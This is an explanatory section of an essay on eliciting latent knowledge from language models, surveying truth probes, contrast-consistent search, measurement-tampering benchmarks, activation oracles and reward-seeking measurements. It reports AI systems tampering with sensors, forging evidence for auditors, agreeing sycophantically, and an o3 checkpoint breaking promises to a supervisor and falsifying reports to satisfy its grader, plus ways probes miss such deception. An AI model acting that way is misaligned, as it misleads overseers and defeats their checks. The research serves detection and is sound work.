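If people's labels are what misleads a reporter, one remedy is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average for each kind, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes". The probe then gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$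 of being true, and training minimises the average of

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Training uses no labels for which answers are right, but someone still has to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice scored better.

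Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to remove any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

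The experiment shows that a probe can be more robust than the model's output, and the probe looks like a translator that keeps working while the output goes wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that the model knew the right answers and imitated wrong ones. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prompt may just have been unfamiliar.

A more basic problem is that the loss has no term for truth. Under the earlier plan for the vault, the predictor gives a 3% chance that the diamond is there, but a viewer would be 99% sure it is. The table shows the loss on that case for four features a probe might find.

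| What the probe reads | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor's estimate | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0009 |
| A confident viewer's opinion | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| An undecided viewer's opinion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| An arbitrary split of questions into two groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator has a lower loss than the translator because the viewer is more certain than the predictor. Cases where viewers are undecided but the predictor isn't would favour the translator. Developers could add as many of these as they liked, since the method needs no labels, but an arbitrary feature would still have the lowest loss.

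Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists some less arbitrary rivals, such as "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify". *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of each question, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

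Training probes with labels doesn't remove the problem either. Azaria and Mitchell did this and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's datasets included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes had found something that matched truth only for sentences of one form.

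### Models with a planted mistake

The models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, can also be used to test probes. The researchers trained 96 of them, each on one of 12 sets of questions. In the addition set, Alice accepts 23 + 41 = 64. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 64 and accepts 74.

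The researchers trained their probes only on Alice's questions, where the right answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. The two differ on Bob's questions. On those, probes on the models' middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes gave the model's output instead.

In the hardest test, the probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best kind of probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions, with the right answers as labels, scored 0.87. The best probes therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. They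 recovered 89% when the test questions were not harder than the training questions.

In the vault example, Bob corresponds to an evaluator who makes a learnable mistake, and the model's output simulates him. A network can evidently do this and still hold the right answer in a form that a simple probe can read. This is encouraging, but the same training also rewarded right answers for Alice, so computing them was useful during training. The experiment also doesn't separate truth from human opinion. Nobody was fooled about the questions, so a probe that read what a careful person would say would have done just as well.

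On the same models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the difference when it was fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when it was fitted to all the questions, including Bob's. The method's main advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from cases nobody can label. It may have done worse with all the questions because Bob's answers to a question and its negation are as consistent as Alice's.

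### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the original problem by withholding the truth from training. One of its four datasets is a SmartVault made of code, a list that contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of Python on the list. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The robber takes the diamond, and all three measurements are still positive.

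The training data had 5,000 trusted cases, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted cases, a tenth of which were fakes like this one. A model learned to predict the measurements. The task was then to tell real diamonds from fakes without seeing the true answer for any untrusted case. Roger and colleagues kept those answers mainly for scoring.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the Python vault, though none matched a probe trained on the truth. One of them looks for traces of failed tampering. When one sensor detects a diamond and another doesn't, anybody can see that something is wrong, so developers can train a probe to separate such cases from the trusted ones. They then run the probe on cases where all the sensors agree. This requires no labels from someone who understands the tampering, but the AI's tampering must sometimes fail, because otherwise there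 are no conflicting readings to learn from.

The second dataset consists of stories about an AI with a profit target, which may make the money or forge the evidence that an auditor will check. Looking for traces of tampering again worked best. But probes trained only to recognise success in the trusted stories scored forged successes higher than real ones more than half the time. A simulator of the auditor might do the same, because a good forger plans for the audit, which an honest trader may not do. The labels for what really happened are weaker here than in the Python vault dataset, because GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the verdict on whether the money was really there. The dataset therefore compares one GPT-4 judgement with another.

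The fourth dataset is the most practical. The task is to determine whether a program is correct or merely passes its tests, and no technique did much better than the baselines.

### Truth, opinion or the expected answer?

More recent studies examine what seemingly successful probes track. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap between objective facts and widely accepted human beliefs, because language models learn largely by imitating human writing.

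One way to separate the two is to use beliefs that people have since given up. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested plausible falsehoods that people in a past era believed (the claim that bad air causes the flu would be one). A probe trained to pick out these statements used a direction in the model's activations almost at right angles to the one the paper's truth probe used. So a model can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". But almost everyone now rejects such beliefs, so in these cases truth coincides with present-day opinion, which is what a simulator of today's labellers would report.

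Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, is a closer everyday counterpart of human simulation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of true and false statement worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Probes carried over between sycophancy and the other types much better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. Probes trained on all the types together worked on all of them, so a shared direction does exist, but training on the ordinary examples alone doesn't find it.

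*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built test sets in which truth conflicts with one other property that a probe might detect instead: how likely the statement is as text, what the character the model is playing believes, or whether the model is following its instructions. Many probes missed the false statements that models made while playing characters who deny the facts. Standard training data can't prevent this because it doesn't separate the default assistant's beliefs from those of a character the model plays.

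*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe fitted only where the model complies with its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer those instructions prescribe. Testing the probe on held-out cases from the same source won't expose the failure, because those cases have the same defect. The truth was still in the activations. A probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000 in the main model's final layer, but the mixture included labelled cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ.

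Even a factually correct label can also be wrong about what the model treats as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the claim that Bissau is in Congo. We can check on a map that the claim is false, but we don't know whether the model treats it as true. If it does, an honest reporter should report the claim as true, but the label "false" trains the probe to report it as false.

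### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** A claim and its negation should get opposite readings, and two wordings of one claim should get the same reading. The method should also work for combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
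- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for every subject, from cities to numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state as it would rely on a belief when it works out what to write.

We can apply these to the best probe for the Alice and Bob models, which uses activations from both the "true" and the "false" version of each answer. Its accuracy is good, at 0.79 on questions harder than any it trained on. There is some evidence of coherence across wordings. On one model, Mistral 7B, the probe recovered 87% of the difference between Bob's answers and the right ones when every question had the same wording, and 83% when the questions had a mixture of at least ten different wordings. Contrast-consistent search fell from 67% to about zero in the same comparison.

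The experiment provides little evidence about uniformity, because each model learned only one set of questions. Other evidence is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others, because the directions they used were nearly perpendicular. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since researchers with better tools might find a common scheme behind directions that look unrelated.

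The researchers found that directions from a simpler kind of probe, the difference between the average activations for true and false cases, influenced the models' output far more than directions found by ordinary logistic regression. The state that is easiest to read may therefore not be the one the model relies on. Bob's questions complicate the standard further, because the activations can contain the right answer while the output follows a different rule.

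None of the four standards rules out a human simulator, though. Suppose a reporter has a state for "a viewer would think so". The state is accurate on every question that people can answer. It is coherent if the imagined viewer's beliefs are, and uniform if the reporter imagines the same viewer for every subject. The reporter also uses the state, and reversing it would make the reporter's answers worse on any test that people can mark. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to saying this when they note that accuracy tests need settled facts, and that many other properties coincide with truth on those facts. To show that the simulator's state is inaccurate, we would need questions that the viewer gets wrong and we get right.

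### Asking about activations in words

The reporter in the vault answers questions, while a probe returns only a single number. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built something much closer to that reporter. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations and a question about them as input, and to reply in ordinary language. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt. They trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and requests to guess the text before or after the point the activations came from.

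An oracle might reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. It would then be using the activations only to recover what a person could read, much as a human simulator uses the predictor only for its footage. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues asked about things that weren't in the text.

One test used models that *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced for this kind of research. Each model plays the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it, and the word appears in neither its training data nor its prompt. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, models learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle was given activations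 from a prompt containing only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food or home country, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

When the oracle gets these right, it is translating something in the activations, since someone reading only the text couldn't know the answer. But a human simulator would merely lack the answer in these tests, while in the vault it gives a wrong answer confidently. It is harder to determine how an oracle answers when the activations indicate something different from the label a person would have written. The training labels for "Is this statement true?" come from existing datasets of statements that people could check.

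Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles also guess when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty, and that their answers are often wrong. The wording of a "yes" about the diamond would not show whether it was a translation, a simulation or a guess.

### Changing the evaluator

Other experiments keep the facts fixed and vary what the model is told or taught about its evaluator. Harris and colleagues' Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which reduced false agreement with users on simple sums, adds a label describing the evaluator to each prompt. In training, the label indicated how suggestible the evaluator was. When a user's sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for pointing this out and $s$ for agreeing, where $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the test, the label described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all. Average accuracy rose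 from 51.5% to 73.8%, while a control group with shuffled labels didn't improve.

The extrapolation was smaller than it sounds, because pointing out the mistake already earned more than agreeing in about half of the training range, where $s$ was below 1. The model's false agreement also rose with the suggestibility of the evaluator described in the label, as a good simulator's would. When the described evaluator can't be swayed about one-digit sums, that simulator and a translator give the same answers.

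In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model only on politically slanted writing, labelled by slant, and then asked it for writing under the label "unbiased". Its rate of even-handed treatment was 64.8%, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so labelling limited the harm from the slanted data but didn't undo it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. So the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the developers want the opposite, and another copy on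 documents with the preferences swapped. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and pick the answer they think the tester wants.

Both preferences have to change together. In early trials the documents described only one authority, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must agree with EU law, and adopted the style. Setting the grader against another authority removes this ambiguity. Let $p$ be how often a model shows some behaviour when it believes that the grader wants it and the developers don't, and $q$ how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure is

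$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please each of the grader, the users and the developers. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the model it was made from already did.

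They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the developers want honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which a model can falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Across 14 evaluations of coding style, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences also grew on average, though the evidence for an increase was mixed in some of them.

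The late version is a fairly clear case of what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, at least on these tasks. In one transcript, its reasoning includes the leadership's view that a broken promise is a serious failure, then turns to how the grader will score the task. The model breaks the promise, acting on the grader's standard although it also represents the leadership's. This result is about the model's actions rather than its answers to questions about the world, but a reporter learns to answer through the same kind of training.

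### Keeping the answer from the labellers

A truth probe or an activation oracle trained on human labels is also a reporter. Even if the labels are correct, it could, like the vault's reporter, be either translating the model's states or simulating the labellers. Using a probe to check a suspect reporter therefore raises the same question about the probe.

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the labeller to know the truth. Roger and colleagues could score a technique on fakes because they had written the code that stole the diamond, while the technique learned only from the measurements. Test cases where the truth conflicts with opinion, likelihood or instructions serve the same purpose, as long as nobody trains on them. Adding such cases to the training data, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* did, improves the probe, but developers then need new disagreements to test it. All these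 designs test only the kinds of deception that the researchers could think of and build.

The contrastive method depends less on knowing the truth, and developers could adapt it to the vault. They would teach one copy of the system that the people watching the footage are never fooled, and another that a good fake always fools them, then ask both copies about the same thousand plans. A translator should give the same answers in both copies, because the viewers' skill doesn't affect where the diamond is. A simulator that represents its viewers should give different answers in the two copies wherever it has detected a fake, so the disagreements would identify both the simulator and the suspicious plans, without anyone having to label the plans. Developers wouldn't need to know where the predictor stores information about the diamond, as they would for the test that changes the diamond variable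 and the footage separately.

This test would miss a cruder reporter that had only learned to say "yes" to reassuring footage. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can reliably do what earns reward without representing the grader at all. Such a reporter would have no beliefs about viewers to change, so both copies would say "yes" to the same fakes. The developers would need at least one known fake to catch it.
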